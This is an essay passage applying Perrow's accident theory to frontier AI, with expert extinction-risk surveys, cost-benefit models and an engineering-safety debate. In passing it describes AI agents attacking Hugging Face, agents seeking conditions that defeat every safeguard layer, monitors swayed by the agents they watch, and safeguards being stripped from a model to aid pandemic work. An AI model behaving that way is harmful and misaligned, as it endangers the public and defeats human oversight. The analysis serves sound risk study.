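Suppose three layers each fail 10 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If their failures are fully correlated, so that whenever one layer fails the others do too, the probability is 10 percent. The two extra layers then add no protection, and the risk is a hundred times what it would be if the failures were independent.

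Real safeguards will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose some condition occurs 2 percent of the time and defeats all three layers, while their other failures are independent. To keep each layer's total failure rate at 10 percent, it must fail about 8.2 percent of the time when the condition is absent. The chance that all three fail is then

0.02 + 0.98 × (0.082)³ ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 percent. That is twenty times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared condition. Someone who tested each layer separately would find the same 10 percent failure rate in all these cases and could not tell them apart.

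Dung and Mai checked seven AI alignment techniques against seven general failure modes. For example, developers may be unwilling to accept the loss of performance that a safe system requires, or capabilities may jump beyond the level at which a technique works. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these failure modes, though they also differ notably. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't provide a measured correlation for the formula. It also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which Dung and Mai consider promising because these methods work differently from the techniques they studied.

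In July several of OpenAI's layers of protection were missing at once. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do without them, and its monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover these tests. The shared weakness was organizational, in that the company gave an internal test less protection than a public product, although the agents in the test could also reach the outside world. OpenAI now says its security controls must overlap and be independent of one another.

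Independence will be hard to achieve if developers use AI models to monitor other AI models. A monitor built from the same model as the agents may miss the same things or be swayed by the same arguments. Wijk and colleagues had a version of this problem, because GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. The problem is worse if agents search for conditions under which every layer fails. The calculations above assume that those conditions arise by chance.

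This gives developers a reason to prefer variety to quality in some cases, as Dung and Mai recommend. Suppose two layers fail together 10 percent of the time. Adding a third layer that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the other two also fail, lowers the chance of all three failing together to 5 percent. Adding one that fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the other two, lowers it to 3 percent.

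## What frontier AI could destroy, and what giving it up would cost

Perrow expects accidents in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. In deciding whether to give a technology up, he also considers how much harm its worst accident could do and what people would lose without it. Both may be greater for frontier AI than for anything on his chart, but nobody has measured either well.

### How likely experts think extinction is

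AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers gave an average probability of 18.3 percent that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in the 2023 survey. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

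These estimates include outcomes short of extinction. The 2023 wording, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints, covers extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A future in which everyone survives but machines make all the important decisions would count.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group randomly assigns people different versions of the question, and that every version had a median of 5 or 10 percent in 2023. The wording of this question therefore seems to matter little, but wording matters far more elsewhere in the survey. The researchers surveyed gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave even odds for 2098. The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large.

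The sample has problems too. About 10 percent of the 19,874 researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks people at frontier AI companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less. How people enter a sample can change the result a great deal. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5 percent.

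Some people inside the companies give numbers close to the survey's. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent, though he calls the risk from present models low. In interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 percent, which he considers absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the interviews' organizers call their sample unrepresentative.

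Professional forecasters are less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow, and at 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The same experts would presumably give extinction a lower chance, since it is a much stricter outcome.

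Other widely reported numbers concern much smaller disasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the study counts losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cause losses that large. Such figures are relevant to regulation, but they shouldn't count as evidence about extinction.

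### Estimates without a tested model

A sceptic can fairly object that none of these numbers comes from a tested model. Engineers could compare their predictions about reactor accidents with 16,000 reactor-years of experience, and the predictions proved too optimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes the danger seriously, concedes that no "objective" probability is available, that people define doom differently, and that estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop.

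Richard Hanania, a political commentator, notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the chance at 1 percent or less and another quarter put it at 25 percent or more. Outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but he sees none here.

Waiting won't settle the disagreement quickly. Suppose one person thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction in the next ten years, and another thinks the chance is 1 percent. People can only learn from the outcome if humanity survives, and survival would favor the second estimate by a ratio of just 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. That would hardly change anyone's mind. Smaller accidents and a better understanding of the systems could provide more evidence.

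The lack of a model is also a problem for anyone who thinks the risk is tiny. A reader replying to Hanania argues that whether the chance of extinction is 2 percent or 17 percent, the policy should be much the same: lower it by several orders of magnitude. Another reader points out that some optimistic forecasters probably assume governments will ban or restrict dangerous AI. The forecasting panel's written comments give this some support, because some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before a very large one could happen. Using such forecasts to argue that no rules are needed would undermine the assumption behind them.

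In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop the methods behind today's AI, calls a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also says that nobody knows how to estimate it. The surveys can sensibly be read the same way, as poor evidence that the chance is 10 percent rather than 2 percent, but decent evidence that many well-informed people can't rule extinction out.

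This may be enough to place AI on Perrow's chart, whose horizontal axis shows how much harm a technology's accidents could do. An accident that ended humanity would harm bystanders everywhere on Earth and all future generations. If such an accident is possible at all, AI belongs at the far end of the axis, beyond nuclear power.

However, Perrow's axis covers accidents, and some of the danger from AI comes from deliberate misuse. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues that people worry too much about AI escaping control and too little about the power it would give its users. He asks what would happen if a member of a doomsday cult asked a superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at virtually any cognitive task, to design a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. A well-aligned system would refuse, but someone could remove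 its safeguards. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that for a few hundred dollars he could modify a freely available model to be much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. AI's full catastrophic potential is therefore larger than the part Perrow's theory covers.

### The engineer's risk matrix

In December 2025, a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer compared these estimates with the risks that refinery operators accept. His essay, *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, appeared in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose authors speak only for themselves. It doesn't mention Perrow, but it gives a numerical limit, which Perrow's chart lacks.

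Engineers in the oil and gas industry plot each risk on a grid called a risk matrix. One side gives the probability per year, usually rounded to the nearest power of ten, and the other gives the severity of the outcome. The essay gives four examples, in which the hazards are real but the probabilities are made up:

| Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Steam from an opened valve burns a worker | 1 in 10 |
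| An old tower falls and kills people nearby | 1 in 100 |
| Excess pressure bursts a heat exchanger, with a maiming injury | 1 in 1,000 |
| Escaping gas poisons a member of the crew | 1 in 10,000 |

A risk's probability and severity determine its coloured zone. A well-run company may tolerate an orange risk for a while if it has scheduled repairs and watches the hazard closely. If it can't reduce a red risk even temporarily, it may shut down the whole plant. The highest risk such companies routinely accept from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing one person, about the same as an average American's chance of dying in a car crash.

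Some people knowingly accept much more risk. NASA's limit for a crewed mission is a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches has been closer to 1 percent. But astronauts volunteer, unlike people who live downwind of a refinery. According to the essay, when an accident could kill hundreds or thousands of people, companies do far more analysis, add several layers of protection, and don't begin an operation unless they can show that it is safe enough.

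For AI, the engineer takes extinction as the worst credible outcome and uses the 5 to 10 percent median from the 2023 survey as its probability, which requires him to draw a larger matrix. He then compares the lower figure with a limit the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project, when some scientists feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Before anyone had calculated the probability of this, Compton decided to leave the project if it was above 3 in 1,000,000. A 5 percent chance is about 17,000 times higher.

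The engineer admits that the figures he compares measure different things, because the 5 percent is a total for a whole field, whereas a refinery's limits apply to one source of risk in one year. As a rough correction, spreading the 5 percent evenly over 50 years gives about 1 in 1,000 per year, which is still ten times the refinery's limit, and the accident would kill eight billion people instead of one. He also acknowledges leaving out the benefits of AI, which is a more serious flaw because Perrow's rule requires counting them.

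Another weakness is that putting a survey answer on a risk matrix makes it look like a measurement. Risk matrices work because engineers have failure records and detailed models of how things break. If a 5 percent guess is enough to stop a technology, people could stop almost anything by persuading enough experts to worry about it.

The argument can hold even with a much lower estimate, though. If the survey overstated the danger a thousandfold, the risk would be 1 in 20,000, still about 17 times Compton's limit. A sceptic who accepts that limit therefore has to show that the chance is below a few in a million, and can't do so just by doubting the survey. Compton's colleagues could show the equivalent because they understood the physics of the atmosphere well enough to calculate the answer. A sceptic can instead reject the limit as far too strict for a technology with large benefits, which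 seems the better reply.

The engineer doesn't expect to meet it. He guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Together, these would at best bring a 5 percent risk down to the same 1 in 20,000. He thinks humanity should not build superintelligence until it has the expertise to do so safely, and he asks AI companies to state how much risk they believe remains after their precautions. As far as he knows, none has published anything like a concrete estimate.

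### What people would give up

Perrow's vertical axis is the cost of alternatives, and he was wrong about nuclear power mostly because he underestimated it. The largest potential losses from giving up frontier AI are benefits that don't exist yet.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about them in June and July 2026. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the median expert's answers for two futures, a slow one in which AI remains a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans.

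| | Recent figure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050** | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| **US life expectancy, 2100** | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts also expected economic growth in rich countries to reach 5 percent a year by 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2 percent over the past two decades. Poorer countries would gain less.

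These forecasts are no better tested than the forecasts of catastrophe. Many on the panel doubted that new treatments would help much, because deaths from these three diseases result largely from poverty and weak health systems. They expected life satisfaction around the world to stay nearly flat however fast AI advanced. If they are right about life satisfaction, the case for taking large risks to become richer is weaker, but preventing a million deaths a year would be just as valuable.

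The same institute asked about both harms and benefits, so the two can be roughly compared. Moving from the slow future to the rapid one raises the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 from 2 to 10 percent. With a population of eight billion, an extra 8 percent chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity means at least 64 million expected deaths. Saving 1.1 million people a year from the three diseases would take about 58 years to offset that. Longer lives would add a good deal to the benefits, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would multiply the harm by ten. Combining medians from separate questions is also dubious, so the comparison could easily come out the other way, but it suggests that neither the harms nor the benefits are negligible.

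Giving up AI would also take away benefits people already have. The panel estimated that American chatbot users would need to be paid about $450 on average to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 by 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users accounts for much of that average. According to the Los Angeles Times, AI systems have already helped solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades, sped up scientific discovery, and designed new viruses, which could count as either a benefit or a danger.

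Nielsen thinks this overlap is unavoidable, because a system that finds out how the world works will find dangerous truths along with useful ones. Quantum mechanics led to modern materials and much of molecular biology, but it also helped physicists build nuclear weapons, and he doubts that anyone could have had those benefits without the weapons. A reader of Hanania likewise argues that an AI clever enough to cure every disease would probably also be clever enough to kill everyone.

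### How much risk growth could justify

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much existential risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. His model aims to show which assumptions matter, not to produce an exact answer.

Suppose AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year while society uses it, but also has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using it at any time and keep the income it has reached. Let c be income relative to today. Suppose also that the value of being alive for a year is

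u = 6 + ln c.

This is "log utility", which means that each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. The 6 means that a year of life today is worth about six times what a person consumes in that year.

Using AI for another year adds about 0.10 to u. It also brings a 1 percent chance of losing everything, which costs 0.01 × u. Continuing is therefore worthwhile as long as

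0.10 > 0.01 × u, or u < 10.

Since u starts at 6 and rises by 0.10 a year, it reaches 10 after 40 years. Incomes are then about 55 times higher than today (e⁴). American income per person only doubled over the past 40 years, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. But the chance that everyone has died by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent, which matches the one-in-three gamble that Jones reports for log utility.

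Most people would probably find that gamble appalling. Jones traces it to the assumption that extra income never loses its appeal. If people instead get less and less from each doubling, as he thinks plausible, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Economists describe this with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. Keeping the other assumptions the same gives these results:

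| Risk aversion | Years of using AI | Final income compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

At a risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life can never rise above 7, even with infinite income. It starts at 6, so no amount of money would justify a one-off risk above one in seven. The average answer in the AI Impacts survey exceeds that limit.

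The answers are also very sensitive to the yearly risk. With log utility, society should use AI for 40 years if the risk is 1 percent a year, but should never start if it is 2 percent, because continuing would then require u to be below 5 and it is already 6. Experts can't tell these two risks apart, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to proceed.

Longer lives can justify more risk than money can. A person whose life expectancy rose from 85 to 95 years could accept up to about a 10.5 percent risk of dying at the outset and still expect to live as long on average. Coincidentally, that is almost exactly the median estimate in the survey. Readers discuss this part of Jones's model in the LessWrong thread *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, where one objects that it "massively overvalues options that risk extinction" because it leaves out the real arguments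 against extinction.

The objection is strong if people who haven't been born count. About 130 million babies are born each year. If humanity would otherwise last another thousand years at that rate, extinction would prevent 130 billion lives, and no improvement in the lives of the eight billion people living today could easily make up for that. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing a life harms anyone. Perrow included future generations among the victims of technology, but he mainly meant people who would be born and suffer from contamination, not people who would never exist.

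### Postponing the benefits

So far this section has compared having the benefits of AI with never having them. A society that halts development for ten years and then resumes it loses ten years of benefits, which is much less than losing them forever. Perrow's chart has no place for a temporary halt, because it classes a technology as either abandoned or not.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of humanity. If superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. Counting only people alive today, that delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 7.5 points, which is three-quarters of the risk for someone who starts with a 10 percent estimate.

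That assumption favours speed about as much as any could. If the benefit were instead preventing the 1.1 million deaths a year in the panel's forecast for 2050, a ten-year delay would need to lower the risk by only about 0.14 percentage points, or a seventieth of the risk. The case for waiting therefore depends less on whether the risk is 5 or 10 percent than on how much safer people would make AI during the delay.

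### What exactly to abandon

"Frontier AI" covers several things that a government could give up separately. Perrow's critics complained that he classified industries when he should have classified designs, and the same mistake would be easy to make with frontier AI.

Biologists recently gave up a narrow line of research without giving up the rest of synthetic biology. Some had been working towards mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. When they realized that immune systems might fail to recognize such organisms, Nielsen reports, many of them publicly abandoned the work and explained the danger in *Science*.

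Giving up superintelligence would similarly leave today's models in use. It would avoid most of the extinction scenarios, nearly all of which involve systems more capable than people. The loss would be roughly the gap between the panel's slow and rapid futures. Narrow systems could make up part of that loss. AlphaFold and related systems already outperform the best human scientists at some work on proteins, and AlphaChip takes hours to produce computer-chip layouts that used to take people weeks or months. Neither needs to be able to run a company or break into a server. But nobody knows how much of the rapid future narrow systems could deliver, particularly if the hard part of curing a disease is deciding what to investigate.

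A limit on the scale of training would be easier to define than a ban on superintelligence, because authorities could count computer chips without agreeing on what intelligence is. But it would work only as long as danger grows with scale. If developers learned to build a dangerous system with less computing power, the limit would be too high. It would also block some large but harmless models.

Governments could also leave the models unrestricted and restrict only agents that act on live systems without human approval. This would directly address what happened at Hugging Face, where the damage came from agents that could reach the internet. Companies would save less labour, but people could still ask the models questions and check the answers before acting on them. The rule would do little to stop Nielsen's cultist, who needs only good advice from a model.

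Giving up all general-purpose AI would sacrifice the most benefits and add the least safety, if today's models are as unlikely to cause a catastrophe as Hubinger thinks. It also couldn't be done completely, because nobody can recall the models people have already downloaded. These older models may be good enough for much everyday work, but they would still pose some of the risk, whatever governments decide about new ones.

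Legislators have started to separate these choices. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence but halt other advanced AI only until a new regulator had set rules, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

### Placing frontier AI on the chart

Applications of Perrow's theory to AI have generally offered only warnings and proposals for regulation or better management, and Bianchi and colleagues reject abandonment outright. The engineer's essay calls for a halt, but it bases this on the size of the risk rather than on complexity and coupling, and it would allow superintelligence once people know how to build it safely. So none of these works uses Perrow's own criteria to place frontier AI among the technologies that should be abandoned.

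Someone could still argue for abandoning superintelligence. It has the highest catastrophic potential of any technology, and almost everyone it endangers is a bystander who never agreed to the risk. The Navy learned to run carriers by having accidents, but an organization can't learn to run superintelligence that way if one accident could be the last. Most people would lose nothing they have today if nobody built it. Perrow's usual reason for abandonment would then apply more strongly than it did to nuclear power, where the worst accident would have contaminated a region.

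The argument for abandoning frontier AI is weakest on the cost of alternatives. Other sources of electricity can replace nuclear power, but no one has an equally good replacement for a technology that might add ten years to people's lives. In a similar case, Perrow recommended restricting recombinant DNA rather than abandoning it, because of its possible benefits.

Restriction also has support among the people who build AI. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They want society to have "the option to buy time", and they say competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Researchers in general are more divided about pace. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 percent said they would be most optimistic about the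 next five years if AI developed faster, 34 percent if it developed more slowly, and 29 percent if it continued at its current speed. But 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety.

People who would tolerate AI and improve it can point out that societies have long allowed most new technologies and dealt with problems as they arose. Nielsen says that for every leaded petrol or asbestos, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He calls this the best sceptical response to his own argument. This approach suits today's chatbots well, because their failures are frequent, mostly small and easy to learn from, but it depends on society surviving its first mistakes. Nielsen thinks it will work in the short term but expects it to fail if capabilities jump faster than institutions can adapt.

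The class therefore depends on what is being classified:

| What society might give up | Catastrophic potential | Cost of doing without it | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing models and narrow systems | Low, by most accounts | High and immediate | Tolerate and improve |
| Agents with live access and no human approval | Moderate, and rising with their abilities | Moderate, since people could approve important steps | Restrict |
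| Training beyond a set scale | Unknown before training | Uncertain, possibly large | Restrict |
| Superintelligence | Possibly everyone | Very high if given up for good, lower if postponed | Restrict, as far as not building it for now |

The last row is the most debatable. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million could reasonably move superintelligence to a milder class, while someone who thinks the risk can never fall much below 10 percent should move it to the abandon class. Perrow's chart can't settle this disagreement because we can't tell from a technology's complexity or coupling whether more research will reduce its risk.

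## How the argument differs from the claim that the science is missing

Perrow had little to say about whether research could make a dangerous technology safe, which many people who worry about AI consider the main question. They believe catastrophic risk comes mainly from missing knowledge, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system safe and running one carefully wouldn't be enough. This argument can lead to the same demand as Perrow's, that developers stop, but for a different reason.

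### What engineers know before they build

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) starts from how engineers in other fields build things that have to work the first time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do whatever a very capable person can do. Byrnes has researched AI safety full time since 2021. Before that, he was a physicist at a firm where his colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a component of the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. He didn't work on those projects and doesn't claim to be an expert in them.

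As he describes it, these engineers have three kinds of knowledge before they build:

- They have a specification, which says exactly what the device should do in every situation they care about. A sensor might have to report some quantity every few milliseconds, with noise and drift below set limits.
- They know the environment, including the temperatures, vibrations and loads the device will meet, and any adversaries who might interfere with it.
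- They have models that predict how the whole device will perform from the properties of its parts, including what happens when a part fails.

The engineers then compare the models with simulations and laboratory tests. A test that gave only a pass or a fail would be much less useful, because they need many measurements to check against the predictions. If a measurement differs from its prediction, the models have left something out, and the team can find it before launch. Byrnes's colleagues could not test their component in the Sun's atmosphere beforehand, but it worked there.

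None of this knowledge exists for human-level autonomous AI. Byrnes imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification in 1994 that covered cloud computing, because he and his employees had not yet invented that business. An AGI would be valuable because it too could work out what to do when nobody else knew. Its environment would also be hard to describe in advance, because many such systems would be changing the world at once. And no one can predict from a model's parameters what it will do in a new situation.

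Byrnes thinks the engineers' practices are the "bare minimum" for getting something right the first time in new conditions, so someone has to find an equivalent for AI. A specification for AI would probably have to describe the system's motives rather than its actions. He says he doesn't know how to write one, or how anyone would test it.

His argument applies to AI that runs organizations for years without supervision, which he doubts language models will ever do. The argument is much weaker against a model that answers questions, because someone can check the answer before using it.

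### Achiam's case for ordinary engineering

Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam, who spent nearly nine years at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as 'Chief Futurist'* (Panda, 2026), Achiam led a team responsible for keeping the company's models safe and in line with human values until OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026. He announced in July that he was leaving the company.

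Achiam wrote in 2021 that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopt the safety practices of other engineering professions. He said that people worried about extinction had rejected those practices, and called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that such clever people had ever made. In 2022 he asked for hundreds of pages of documentation setting out, for each use of AI, how the system should behave and how much error is acceptable.

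Zvi Mowshowitz's *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* collects Achiam's fuller reasons. Achiam expects companies to hand AI more and more decisions because of market demand. He therefore considers a safety plan that depends on AI never getting power "dead on arrival", along with general questions such as how to detect a system that seeks power. He thinks developers should instead study the decisions AI will make. They should ask how to stop it from making financial choices that could ruin its owners, how much computing power it may allocate to its own retraining, and how to keep it from influencing politics. In each field they would collect data, model the process and turn the limits into training objectives.

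This is a good plan for jobs that people already understand. A bank can recognize a ruinous trade and cap how much an AI agent may spend. The plan fails in the case that worries Byrnes, when the AI does something for which no field of expertise exists yet.

Part of the disagreement is about probability. Achiam accepts that AI could cause human extinction, but he put the chance that everyone will be dead within ten years at about one in a million. If he is right, ordinary engineering only has to deal with ordinary accidents. Mowshowitz finds the figure alarming because he thinks nobody's model of the future is reliable enough to justify it. The surveys of AI researchers give his objection some support, since they show how little anyone can rule out.

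Mowshowitz agrees with Achiam that ordinary practices are necessary, and says that some leading developers fall well short of them. He doesn't think they are sufficient, except that developers who followed them might "realize you need to stop". I find that possibility the most interesting. A bridge engineer who could not say what load a bridge would bear would not open it, so someone who took Achiam's advice seriously might end up close to Byrnes's position.

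### Prohibitions, gradual steps and off switches

Byrnes anticipated two objections, and his readers raised several more. One objection is that nobody has to specify how an AI should run a company, only what it must not do, and the law already contains a long list of prohibitions. Byrnes replies that a clever system trying to get results will find loopholes if it follows only the letter of such a list. If it reliably follows the spirit, the list could be as short as "don't do bad things". Either way, developers would have to know how to make an AI reliably obey.

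A reader who favours Nancy Leveson's methods offered a better version. Engineers can name the outcomes they want to prevent and then keep the system out of any state in which those outcomes are possible. For example, someone can protect a device from lightning by keeping it indoors during thunderstorms. This doesn't require a full account of good behaviour, but people must be able to recognize the dangerous states and control whether the system enters them. They could lose both abilities when dealing with something much more capable than they are.

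Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers can fix problems by trial and error. Byrnes answers by comparing this to the fear during the Manhattan Project that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, would not show that the full bomb was safe. The analogy is strong for tests that only give a pass or a fail. But if physicists could measure how close each small explosion came to igniting the air, a series of them would be very informative. Gradual progress could help in AI if researchers had a similar measure of how close a model was to dangerous behaviour and a theory of how that distance would change.

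A third reader thought Byrnes was asking robust engineering to solve everything at once, and suggested making a single step in a model's work 99.99 percent reliable and building from there. Byrnes compared this to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track, where it may be extremely reliable yet still fail in cold rain at high speed. He distinguishes reliability, which is success in known conditions, from robustness, which is success when conditions change. Language models are much more reliable than robust. Despite years of work, no developer had made one that people couldn't trick into ignoring its rules.

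The same thread contains a proposal to build a reliable whole from unreliable parts. If 99.9 percent of the AI systems in a data centre were well behaved, they could police the rest, much as institutions function despite being made up of imperfect people. Like layered safeguards, this helps much less if the systems fail together, and a single message might make every copy of one model misbehave.

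Anton Troynikov suggested working from what engineers do understand. They may not know how an AGI will build its company, but they know it needs chips and electricity, so they can limit both and install a simple switch that cuts the power. This is good advice, and Perrow would recognize the remedy because it loosens the coupling. Its weakness, which the July incident exposed, is that people have to notice in time that they should use the switch.

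Someone with experience of running large computer systems warned that beyond about 99.9 percent reliability, each further improvement is far more expensive and requires giving up useful features and quick changes. He thought competition would eliminate any company that made these improvements. This prediction doesn't contradict Byrnes, who also thinks AI companies lack the ability, the culture, the time and mostly even the desire to do such work. So Byrnes's essay, the leading science-first one, also relies on something very like Perrow's political grounds.

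### A mature field for comparison

In *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI companies with American air traffic control. The Federal Aviation Administration handles more than 44,000 flights a day. Over the past two decades there has been about one fatal accident a year, or one in every 20 million flight hours.

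Investigators can write nearly 200 pages about an airline accident. In one case they traced an engine failure to a fan blade that broke after 32,636 cycles of use because of a fatigue crack at its root. A similar blade had failed in 2016 after 38,152 cycles. Inspectors then found 15 more cracked blades, which had averaged about 33,000 cycles. From figures like these, an airline can work out when to inspect or replace a blade.

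An investigator of an AI incident can collect plenty of records but can't reach a conclusion like this. Nobody can identify the part of a model that made it attack Hugging Face and say how much training it usually takes before that part fails. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI systems as "grown rather than crafted", and they think no one could build superintelligence safely under these conditions, however cautious and rigorous the engineering.

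The comparison is somewhat unfair as a judgement of effort, but much fairer as a judgement of knowledge. Aviation had a century of crashes to learn from, and its methods change slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote that developers weren't being "even mildly cautious", which is hard to reconcile with the long reports that OpenAI and outside investigators published after July 2026, or with OpenAI's decision to hold back some training.

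They also say, as Perrow does, that catastrophes often come from many minor malfunctions that happen to combine. The reliability engineer who wrote for MIRI likewise describes a profession that studies near misses as well as statistics. People who make the science-first argument don't deny that organizations matter, but they think good organizations can't do much until someone knows what a safe design looks like.

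### Where the two arguments part

At Three Mile Island, physicists understood the nuclear reaction, engineers understood the valves, and the company had a procedure for nearly everything, but the operators still could not tell what was happening. Perrow argues that people can understand every part of a system and still be surprised by how the parts interact. According to the science-first argument, people don't yet understand the main part of a frontier AI system.

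| | Perrow's argument | Science-first argument |
|---|---|---|
| **What is lacking** | Time, slack and a view of how failures will combine | A specification, and a theory that predicts behaviour in new conditions |
| **Would more knowledge cure it?** | Only in part, since no one can foresee every combination | Yes, or at least nothing else will work without it |
| **When could a halt end?** | After a redesign that makes the system simpler or looser, and otherwise never | When researchers can show that they know how to build the system safely |
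| **What would refute it?** | Complex, tightly coupled systems turn out no more accident-prone than simpler ones with the same hazards | Methods that nobody fully understands keep working as AI becomes far more capable and independent |

Both arguments are hard to refute in practice. Perrow said that accidents would happen eventually, so a defender of his theory can always say that too little time has passed. Refuting the science-first argument would require releasing a very capable AI and seeing whether it behaves, which is the experiment the argument's supporters want to prevent. Weaker evidence could come from researchers regularly and correctly predicting how new models behave in unfamiliar conditions, which would make the claim that the science is missing less plausible each year.

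The table makes the two positions look more separate than they are. Perrow counted poorly understood processes among the causes of complexity, so better science would make a system less complex in his sense. Byrnes says deep understanding is necessary but does not claim it would be enough.

Nuclear weapons show that a technology can still fail in operation after scientists have answered a basic question about its safety. Before the first test, physicists settled whether the atmosphere would ignite. Their answer could not have prevented the bombs from falling near Goldsboro in 1961 or the false alarms at NORAD.

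John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological failure, takes a position between these two. In *737-Cabriolet* (2011), he describes "epistemic accidents", which happen because a belief built into a design turns out to be false, even though engineers had good reasons to hold it. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large section of its roof in flight. Engineers had expected any tear in the fuselage to stay small and release the air pressure safely, but many tiny, closely spaced cracks joined up. This failure did not require a complex, tightly coupled system.

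Like Perrow, Downer thinks such accidents are unavoidable. His reason is that no finite set of tests can prove every theory a design relies on. But he expects them mostly in new kinds of technology, and he thinks engineers learn from them, as aircraft makers did when they changed how they dealt with fatigue after 1988. This fits the science-first view. Applied to superintelligence, his account is more worrying than either of the others, because the theory of safe AI could be well supported and still wrong, and the accident that revealed the mistake might leave nobody to correct it.

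### How much testing can prove

If researchers can't explain why an AI system is safe, they might still try to show that it is by testing it many times. The earlier figure of 30,000 years for a catastrophe that may happen at most once in 10,000 years comes from the same reasoning as the reactor estimates, in which the chance of n years without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean years to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

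(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p.

Showing from experience alone that a system's annual chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 system-years without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 system-years. Showing in the same way that a risk is below Arthur Compton's limit of 3 in 1,000,000 would take a million trials without a failure.

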